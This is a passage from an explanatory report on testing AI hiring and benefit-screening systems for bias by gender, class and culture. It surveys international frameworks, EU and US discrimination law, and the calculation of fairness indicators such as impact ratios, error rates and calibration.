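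The most important question requires the team to name the technical notion of fairness behind the system. UNESCO's examples are individual fairness, demographic parity and equal opportunity, which correspond roughly to similar treatment of similar people, equal selection rates and equal true positive rates. By answering, the team more or less picks one of the moral theories, perhaps without noticing.

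The team then grades each possible harm by its severity, reach and likelihood, and by how far anyone could remedy it. It also describes the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately. UNESCO gives no figures here either, but a team could choose an indicator and a threshold, for example by committing to stop the system if women's selection rate drops below half of men's.

The readiness assessment, launched alongside the impact assessment, examines countries rather than systems, so it is little help for testing a single CV screener. In 2024, UNESCO helped 60 member states bring the Recommendation into their laws and policies. On gender, it runs Women4EthicalAI, a network of experts who help governments and companies give women an equal part in designing and using AI, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*. On culture, independent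 experts launched a report on AI at a UNESCO conference in September 2025 (UNESCO, 2026). These examples are evidence of activity, which is easier to count than any narrowing of the gaps.

### The OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2023 and 2024, partly because of generative AI. One principle, reproduced on the legal site LexBlog, lists "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities" among the benefits AI should bring. It thus presents gender and social inequalities as problems AI should help reduce, rather than as grounds on which to test a system. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes non-discrimination, diversity, fairness and social justice among the values that developers and operators should respect. Neither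 passage mentions culture, unless "diversity" is meant to cover it.

The OECD asks governments to develop comparable indicators, but these measure a country's AI research and use and its progress on the OECD's AI principles. Its definition of an AI system has had more influence. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it. The OECD therefore influences which software needs testing more than how that software is tested.

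An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019 and followed them with a checklist in 2020. *AI for Good*, a report by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, praises the guidelines as actionable and lists their seven requirements, one of which is "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". The experts name women among the groups at risk of exclusion and encourage developers to hire people from different cultures. They base the guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination by social origin or language.

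The checklist is the more useful document for a tester. Developers have to say whether they considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one, whether they consulted the affected communities, and whether they tested the chosen definition with quantitative measures. But they could answer yes to all three questions and still have very poor results. The EU's binding AI Act has since taken over much of the guidelines' role, though its preamble still refers to them.

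The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is the newest of these instruments and probably the most useful for measurement. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An operator first examines the system's context, including any history of discrimination in the sector, and decides whether to use AI at all. The operator then consults the people affected, assesses the severity and probability of each possible harm, and plans how to avoid or reduce it. The severity of a harm depends on how badly it affects people, how many it affects, for how long, and whether anyone can undo it.

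The Council lists 17 characteristics to consider, including sex, gender identity, language, religion, national or social origin, property and birth. This list covers social position much better than US law does. The Council treats culture as a separate area, which includes the right of minorities to enjoy their culture and use their language. But the AI risks it lists under culture mostly concern intellectual property, unreliable data and research ethics, with only a general warning about the diversity of human expression.

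HUDERIA defines a group's "level of exposure" as the proportion of its members whom the system harms. The Council's example is people of low socio-economic status when a model allocates public benefits. Suppose such a model wrongly refuses 90 of 1,000 poor claimants and 200 of 10,000 others. Most of the people it harms are not poor, but the exposure is 9% for poor claimants and 2% for the others. The Council also warns operators not to rely on accuracy alone. It names sensitivity (the true positive rate), precision and specificity (the share of truly unqualified people whom the system rejects), and notes that irregular reporting can hide differences between groups.

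It sets no limit on exposure or error rates. The Council states that its resources are neither best practice nor minimum standards, and it leaves the choice of assessment method to authorities and project teams.

So far, most evidence that HUDERIA is being used comes from training and drafting. About 90 people attended the first HUDERIA Academy in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that an expert meeting discussed an online tool in February 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) also invited 20 local and regional authorities to a course planned for November 2026.

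A working group is putting the HUDERIA method to more concrete use in education by basing guidelines for AI in qualification recognition on it, according to the Council of Europe's *Situational Analysis Report Highlights Human-Centred AI in Qualification Recognition* (2026). Recognition often concerns people who studied abroad, so errors could especially harm people from particular cultures. A published assessment of one real system, with its error rates, would be better evidence for the method than another course.

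### Technical standards

Standards bodies write for engineers, so they are more specific about which calculations to run. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, from 2021, describes where bias comes from and how to measure it, including by comparing selection rates and error rates between groups. Like other technical reports, it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias during a system's life. It covers classification and regression, in which a model sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. A language model that marks CVs out of ten does something similar, but one that writes careers advice for a school-leaver doesn't fit either task well.

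IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals more with process. Developers keep a "bias profile", a record of their decisions about bias from the system's design to its retirement. The profile can help an outside auditor, who would otherwise have to guess why the developer tested some groups and not others.

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework divides risk management into four functions named govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk the organisation may tolerate. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A contract that cites the framework should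 therefore name the version, and it is sensible to do the same for the other standards because their publishers revise them too.

### Do principles without thresholds bind anybody?

Critics say that a principle without a threshold does not bind anyone, and corporate disclosures partly support this view. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports that only 13% publicly claim to follow a formal AI governance framework, and that 53% of those cite the EU AI Act, which is a law. By contrast, 43.7% of all the companies announce an AI strategy or guidelines.

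The same study found that 72% of companies don't report any AI impact assessment. Thomson Reuters writes that 72% conduct none and that fewer than one in ten conduct ethical or human rights assessments. The data come from public disclosures and survey responses, so they support only the weaker claim about reporting, since a company may test its systems without disclosing it. Still, if the frameworks strongly influenced companies, more of them would presumably publicize their assessments.

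Defenders can reply that any universal number would be wrong for most uses. An impact ratio of 0.8 might be tolerable for invitations to a careers fair but unacceptable for emergency housing. The ratio also means very little in small samples. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women get an interview, the ratio is 0.8, and inviting one more woman raises it to 1. A fixed number also encourages operators to improve that number and neglect everything else. Voluntary texts can also shape binding ones, as the OECD's definition of an AI system has done.

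This reply is a convincing defence of leaving numbers out of an international text, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the assessment of a particular system, which all of these instruments allow. The body that pays for the system can fill the gap by writing the quantity to be measured, the limit and the consequence of crossing it into the contract before testing begins. An operator that chooses its own limit has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

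### Whose values?

Another objection is that the frameworks reflect mainly Western values. The EU and the Council of Europe are European, and the OECD's members are mostly rich countries. UNESCO acknowledged in 2021 that low- and middle-income countries had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics, and that this could lead to neglect of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

Testers can easily adopt a framework's list of groups as their own. Caste isn't among the Council of Europe's 17 characteristics. The Council calls the list open-ended, and "social origin" or "birth" could cover caste, but an Indian employer who copied the list into a spreadsheet would have no column for caste. UNESCO's list is better here because it includes descent, which UN human-rights bodies interpret as covering caste.

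The objection also applies to the theories behind the indicators. Most indicators count what happens to individuals and then compare averages, while the southern African ethic of ubuntu, for example, starts from the relationships that make someone a person. UNESCO's Recommendation partly reflects this kind of thinking. It includes the value of living in interconnected societies, on the grounds that everyone belongs to a greater whole that thrives when all its parts do. But this value has no accompanying indicator, and it is hard to see what a CV screener would have to do to satisfy it.

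But equality is hardly just a Western idea. India's constitution bans discrimination by caste and lets the state reserve places in education and public employment for disadvantaged groups, which goes further towards equal selection rates than US law does. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, so its Recommendation at least has broad formal support, although a government's vote is weak evidence of what the country's minorities think. Metrics such as the true positive rate are also calculated the same way everywhere. But the groups to compare, the languages to test and the meaning of "qualified" vary from place to place, and on those the tester should defer to the people affected much more than the frameworks require.

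### From principle to indicator

An operator still has to add a limit to each indicator below, and no system is likely to do well on all of them.

| Principle | What would count as unfair | Indicator | Nearest request in an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | A signal of gender, class or culture changes the decision | Share of paired cases in which the decision changes | Individual fairness, in the impact assessment by UNESCO |
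| Fair equality of opportunity | Equally talented and willing people have different prospects | Gap in true positive rates, reported with the gap in base rates | Equal opportunity, in the same assessment |
| Correction for unchosen disadvantage | Circumstances that people didn't choose lower their chances | Impact ratio, or selection rates at the same rank within each group | Demographic parity, in the same assessment |
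| Relational equality | The system degrades people or leaves them at its mercy | False accusations per 1,000 honest people in each group; longest wait for an official who can reverse a decision | Level of exposure, in HUDERIA by the Council of Europe |
| Recognition of cultures | The service fails people in their own language or demeans them | Error rate for each language and dialect; share of members who accept the portrayal, with women's answers separate | Assessment of effects on language, in the Recommendation by UNESCO |

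## Laws and what each requires to be measured

Discrimination law, unlike the ethical frameworks, can cost an operator money when its system puts a group at a disadvantage. But most discrimination law doesn't require measurement. A claimant has to find the gap between groups, and the operator then has to justify it. Newer AI laws do require testing, though they rarely set a limit on the gap. The US four-fifths rule is the best-known threshold, and the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law is now getting rid of it.

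### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU directives ban indirect discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin at work and in the supply of most goods and services. For religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, the ban covers only work. Once a claimant shows a disadvantage, whoever applies the rule must show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The same law applies to software, so an employer is as responsible for a CV screener as for a height requirement.

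No directive specifies how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. At one point, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but it added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. A tester in Europe should therefore keep the results from every period, including those when the gap was small.

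Claimants often can't get the figures. The Court ruled in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, although a judge may hold the employer's silence against it.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts more of the work on companies. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, control admission to education, mark students, assess claims for public benefits or score people's credit. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer.

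These duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. A system already on the market before the new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply, but a private employer could keep using an old CV screener indefinitely.

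Once the duties apply, a provider must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must also adequately represent the people being assessed, given the system's purpose. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this as a duty about the quality of datasets. It is narrower than a duty to make fair decisions, because a model can pick up bias from a badly chosen target even when every group is well represented. The technical documentation partly fills this gap, because the provider must record the system's accuracy for specific groups and the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. The provider chooses those metrics, and the Act sets no limit for any of them.

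Testing for bias by ethnicity or religion requires data that European privacy law normally forbids companies to process. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, without obliging them to test. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
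- The tester limits reuse of the data and protects them, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The tester deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The tester records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The permission already applies, so providers can start testing before the duty begins. Gender, income and parental occupation are not specially protected data, so testers can collect them under the ordinary privacy rules.

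The Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A ministry that uses AI to screen job applicants has to do an assessment, but a supermarket with the same software normally doesn't. The deployer has to list the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and the steps it will take if harm occurs, but it doesn't have to calculate anything. Under the amendments, the deployer can refer to parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire.

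A provider that finds its system in breach must correct it, withdraw it or disable it. Authorities can also order these steps, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. National equality bodies can obtain the documentation through the authority that supervises the market. This access may be the most valuable part of the Act for victims of discrimination, because it lets someone other than the operator see the figures.

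### Title VII and the four-fifths rule

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court extended the ban to unintended effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which shut out far more Black applicants than White ones, and it could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work. Congress wrote this rule into the statute in 1991. An applicant identifies a practice that causes a disparate impact, and the employer can defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

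The statute contains no number. A Californian advisory committee on employment tests came up with 80% in the early 1970s. Dan Biddle, a specialist in such tests, describes it as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted the figure in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. A smaller gap could count if it was significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one might not if the numbers were small. An employer whose procedure had an adverse impact had to change it or validate it, which means producing evidence that it picks people who do the job better.

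The guidelines apply to each job separately, and aggregate figures can hide gaps in individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the study that found systemic rejection, examined the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all applications, its models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap, even after correction for the hundreds of tests involved. Earlier research by pymetrics had reported only aggregate results and found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

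### The federal retreat since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025 to end disparate-impact enforcement as far as the law allows. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the order requires the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims and drop lawsuits based on them. The EEOC has stopped investigating these claims, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The agency's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected to its new enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools and their "inherent biases".

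On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. It proposed a much narrower reading of the statute, quoted by the law blog Religion Clause (2026). Under that reading, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would be presumed job-related. An applicant would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact was available.

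Other agencies and rules followed quickly:

- In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory because of unintended harm to one group of students, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
- The EEOC withdrew guidelines from 1979 on voluntary affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend a group-conscious remedy by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.
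- In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the selection guidelines themselves, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The agency had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and said it would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines, the National Law Review reports.
- On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which large companies give the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category, a requirement dating from 1966 (NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026)).

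Title VII still applies. A Justice Department opinion doesn't bind the courts, and applicants can still sue for disparate impact, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out to employers tempted to stop monitoring. Judges may well keep using the four-fifths rule as a rough guide, since they never needed the guidelines to look at selection rates. The law firm Ogletree Deakins adds that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, so the same figures can also support a claim of intentional discrimination.

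Paired tests have, if anything, become more important in the US, because the government still enforces the ban on disparate treatment, which protects everyone. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) that a claimant from a majority group faces no higher burden of proof than anyone else. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), like Rozado's study, found a preference for women's names in most of the models it tested from 2024 onwards. An employer that relies on such a model could therefore face claims from men, even if the women it hires are well qualified.

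### New York City and the states

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is unusual in prescribing a calculation. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion must have had it independently audited within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of selection rates. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

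The city can fine an employer for skipping the audit or the notice, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but this law sets no penalty for even a very poor ratio. The published figures could still help an applicant sue under other laws, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing them. The audit covers only tools that carry decisive weight, and it leaves out age, disability and class.

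Illinois took nearly the opposite approach. Since January 2026 it has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a proxy for such a group. Employers must disclose that they use AI, but they don't have to test it.

California's Civil Rights Council regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems from October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how well and how recently they did so, and how they responded to the results.

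Colorado's 2024 AI law was the most ambitious of these laws. As passed, it required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in jobs, education, credit and public services. It also required annual impact assessments, and deployers had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so operators there should rely on the current statute rather than summaries of the original.

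### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading US case, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over 40, joined him. The plaintiffs say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. If that theory holds, vendors bear some of the legal risk themselves.

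In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had stressed how much employers and applicants differ. She answered that evidence common to all the applicants could show whether the system had a disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

The plaintiffs later added claims under California law, and on 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of them to proceed. Workday argued that the state's law doesn't protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside California. Lin ruled that it can, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies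 such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its software considers only qualifications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

In a smaller ruling that month, which may matter more to testers, Lin held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs can't obtain it (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Companies will probably route more of their testing through lawyers as a result. But a company that wants to cite its tests in its defence, as California's regulations invite it to, will generally have to disclose them.

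### Gender, class and culture in the law

All of these laws cover gender. Few cover social position, and they reach culture only through categories such as ethnicity, religion or national origin.

| Law | Gender | Social position | Culture | Figure someone must calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU equality directives | Yes | No | Ethnic origin; religion at work | None |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Arguably, through fundamental rights | Ethnicity, religion, language | Metrics the provider chooses |
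| US Title VII | Yes | No | Race, religion, national origin | None in the statute |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | No | Race or ethnicity | Impact ratios |
| India's constitution | Yes | Caste; poverty through quotas | Religion, race, place of birth | Shares of reserved public posts |
| Britain's Equality Act | Yes | A duty on public bodies in Scotland and Wales | Ethnic and national origin, religion | None for AI systems |

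The "arguably" in the table is based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination by social origin, property and birth. Since providers must look for biases that harm fundamental rights, a cautious provider would also test for class, though nobody has yet established how far that duty goes. US credit law is also a small exception, because it bars lenders from treating people less favorably for receiving public assistance.

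Indian law does the most to address social position, but mainly in the public sector. The central government reserves 15% of its posts for Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, and since 2019 it has reserved 10% for poorer people outside the groups that already had quotas. A public recruiter therefore has to record caste. No general statute bans caste discrimination in private hiring, so a private company may have no caste records and no legal reason to create them. In the United States, Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, while California's governor vetoed a similar bill that year, saying existing law already covered it.

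Scotland and Wales require public bodies making strategic decisions to consider how to reduce unequal outcomes caused by socio-economic disadvantage. A council buying software to assess benefit claims might have to consider the software's effect on poor people, but a claimant can't sue for class discrimination.

Laws that use categories such as ethnic origin to stand in for culture can also miss cultural bias. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and its close partners. The EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because a country of birth doesn't by itself determine a person's ethnicity. For similar reasons, it could be hard to show ethnic discrimination by a model that marks down foreign schools or an unfamiliar writing style.

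### Should the law judge systems by unequal results?

The strongest argument against doing so is that employers may discriminate to avoid liability, since the easiest way to close a gap is to choose people by race or sex until the numbers match. The Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to do this. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because they would have favoured White candidates, and the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII. A gap can also have causes outside the employer's control. The training scheme in the previous section, for example, had an impact ratio of 0.5, although it accepted 80% of the qualified applicants from each class.

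However, intent is a poor test of whether software discriminates. Nobody at Amazon seems to have wanted a model that marked down graduates of women's colleges, and an applicant who had to prove intent would probably have lost. Applicants also can't inspect the model, so its results are often the only evidence they can hope to get.

Former leaders of the federal equality agencies have also replied directly to the Justice Department. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the department relied heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. They also object to the presumption that selection procedures are job-related.

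The department's standard for an employer's defence looks too weak for machine learning. pymetrics trains a model for each client by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees with those of random people from its database. Almost any model built this way has a plausible connection to the job, including one that has only learned what the current staff happen to have in common. Evidence that high scorers do the job better would be a more convincing defence. The department's worry about quotas is a reason not to treat 0.8 as a pass mark, but a much weaker reason not to use it to decide which systems need that evidence, which was roughly its role in the 1978 guidelines.

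## Calculating the outcome indicators and choosing among them

The impact ratio that New York City's auditors calculate shows how much two groups' results differ, but not whether the system picked the right people. Other outcome indicators compare the system's decisions with the correct ones. These indicators often conflict, and most systems cannot be adjusted to satisfy all of them.

In a hypothetical example, a training programme uses software to choose among 2,000 applicants. Half have parents in professional jobs, and half have parents in routine jobs such as cleaning or packing. We assume for now that the programme's staff know which applicants are qualified.

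| | Professional group | Routine group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 |
| Selected: qualified + unqualified | 400 + 100 | 260 + 90 |
| Selection rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 350 ÷ 1,000 = 35% |
| True positive rate | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 260 ÷ 400 = 65% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 90 ÷ 600 = 15% |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 260 ÷ 350 = 74% |

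### Selection rates

The selection rate difference is one group's selection rate minus the other's, here 50% − 35% = 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. An applicant from the routine group is 70% as likely to get a place as one from the other group, which is below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can matter. If the programme took only 5% of applicants from one group and 3.5% from the other, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would shrink to 1.5 points. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. With the original rates, counting rejections (50% and 65%) gives a ratio of 0.77. Reporting both the difference and the ratio takes no extra work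 and makes it harder for an operator to pick the more flattering one.

A tester can calculate both indicators without knowing who was qualified, so they can miss a system that equalises selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this problem. If the programme added 150 unqualified applicants from the routine group, its impact ratio would rise to 1, but precision in that group would drop to 52%. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) warns that a company might do this on purpose, to give a group a bad track record.

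Hardt and colleagues also object that a perfect system can fail the test. Software that selected exactly the 500 and 400 qualified applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.80. Selecting 450 from each group would mean rejecting 50 qualified people and accepting 50 unqualified ones.

### Error rates

The true positive rate gap is 80% − 65% = 15 points, so out of every 100 qualified applicants in each group, the programme admits 15 more from professional families. The false positive rate gap is 20% − 15% = 5 points, so the programme also admits unqualified applicants from professional families more often. Hardt and colleagues use the term equalised odds for the case where both gaps are zero. Both gaps here favour the professional group, because a false positive gives an applicant a place. In fraud detection, a higher false positive rate harms a group, because each false positive is a false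 accusation.

A perfect system passes both tests, so an operator can close these gaps by predicting better. They also help explain the gap in selection rates. With p for the base rate:

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the software had the same error rates for the routine group as for the professional group, it would select 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the routine group. So 6 points of the 15-point gap come from the difference in base rates, and 9 come from the difference in the software's error rates.

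Error rates can't show why the software errs more in one group. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal processes, some of which seem fair and some unfair, can produce identical tables of decisions, outcomes and groups. Even a score that is equally accurate for every group can have unequal error rates.

### Precision and calibration

The precision gap is 80% − 74% = 6 points. A selected applicant from the routine group is less likely to be qualified, which looks as if the programme set that group a lower bar. But it may not have. Suppose the software estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified, and the programme takes everyone at 70% or above:

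| Estimated chance | Professional group, qualified ÷ selected | Routine group, qualified ÷ selected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 ÷ 200 | 57 ÷ 60 |
| 70% | 210 ÷ 300 | 203 ÷ 290 |

Both groups face the same threshold, and scores of 95% and 70% are accurate in both. Precision differs only because the routine group has fewer applicants in the top band. An uneven spread of scores can also produce gaps in error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, and it is their main reason for distrusting every indicator that averages over everyone on one side of a threshold.

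Calibration avoids the problem by comparing people with the same score. A score s is calibrated between groups if

share qualified among those with score s in group A = share qualified among those with score s in group B

for every value of s. The indicator is the gap at each score, or the average gap across score bands. (Some definitions also require a score of 70% to mean a 70% chance.) Calibration matters most when a person reads the score, because it tells them whether to read it in the same way for everyone.

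A calibrated score can still be very unfair. The programme could score applicants only by their parents' jobs, giving everyone in the professional group 50% and everyone in the routine group 40%. Those are the groups' base rates, so the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 45% would exclude the entire routine group. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such scoring to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. A tester should therefore also check whether the scores separate qualified from unqualified people within each group.

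### Individual and counterfactual fairness

All of these indicators compare groups, so they can miss unfairness between two particular people. In symbols, Dwork and colleagues' condition of individual fairness is that for any two people x and y

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is person x's chance of each outcome, D is the difference between two people's chances, and d measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 to 1. D may not exceed d, so if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a place may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The indicator is the share of pairs that break this limit. An ordinary threshold often breaks it. If the threshold is 70%, an applicant who scores 70% gets a place and one who scores 69% doesn't. Complying strictly would require something like a lottery near the threshold.

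*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) shows how hard it is to agree on the measure d, even for two applicants who each have a year's experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to dispute, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose it.

Counterfactual fairness asks whether the same person would have received the same decision as a member of another group:

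P(selected | this person, actual group) = P(selected | this person, other group)

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use a causal model, a set of equations for how factors affect one another, to calculate what the system would have decided if a person had belonged to another group. The tester infers the person's unrecorded background traits from their record, changes their group in the model, recalculates everything the group affects, and runs the system on the new record. The indicator is the share of people whose decision changes.

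This means changing not only one field but also whatever that field would have affected. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that someone of another gender would probably have had different job opportunities, and so a different income. In the training programme, changing the parent's job from "cleaner" to "lawyer" on the form might have no effect. But if the applicant's parent had been a lawyer, the applicant might have gone to a better school and scored higher on the entrance test.

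Kusner and colleagues also show why removing group membership from the data can increase bias. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets premiums by car colour alone overcharges this group. If the insurer adds race to a simple linear model, the model can separate the two reasons for choosing red, and the overcharge disappears.

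This definition comes closest to what people usually mean by discrimination, but it is very hard to apply. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the tester must first choose which imaginary world to use. For example, the tester must decide whether the cleaner's daughter would keep her accent and her neighbourhood, and data seldom settle that.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that for almost any admissions policy built to satisfy causal definitions of fairness, there is an alternative that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer. One prominent definition would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability. This is a strong reason not to design a system around these definitions, but a weaker reason not to use them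 to look for problems. A more practical option, which they also mention, is to change only how the decision-maker perceives the person, for instance through the name on an application. This paired test misses the effect of the better school, but it needs no causal model.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose the programme lowers its threshold for the routine group until both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. It now selects 320 qualified and 120 unqualified applicants from that group, 90 more people than before.

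| Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate difference | 15 points | 6 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate gap | 15 points | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | 5 points | 0 |
| Precision, professional and routine | 80% and 74% | 80% and 73% |

Most of the indicators improve, but the precision gap widens slightly. A cleverer adjustment wouldn't close it without opening another gap. If a group has N members, the system selects p × N × true positive rate qualified people and (1 − p) × N × false positive rate unqualified ones. Among the people it selects, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is also (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

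false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate

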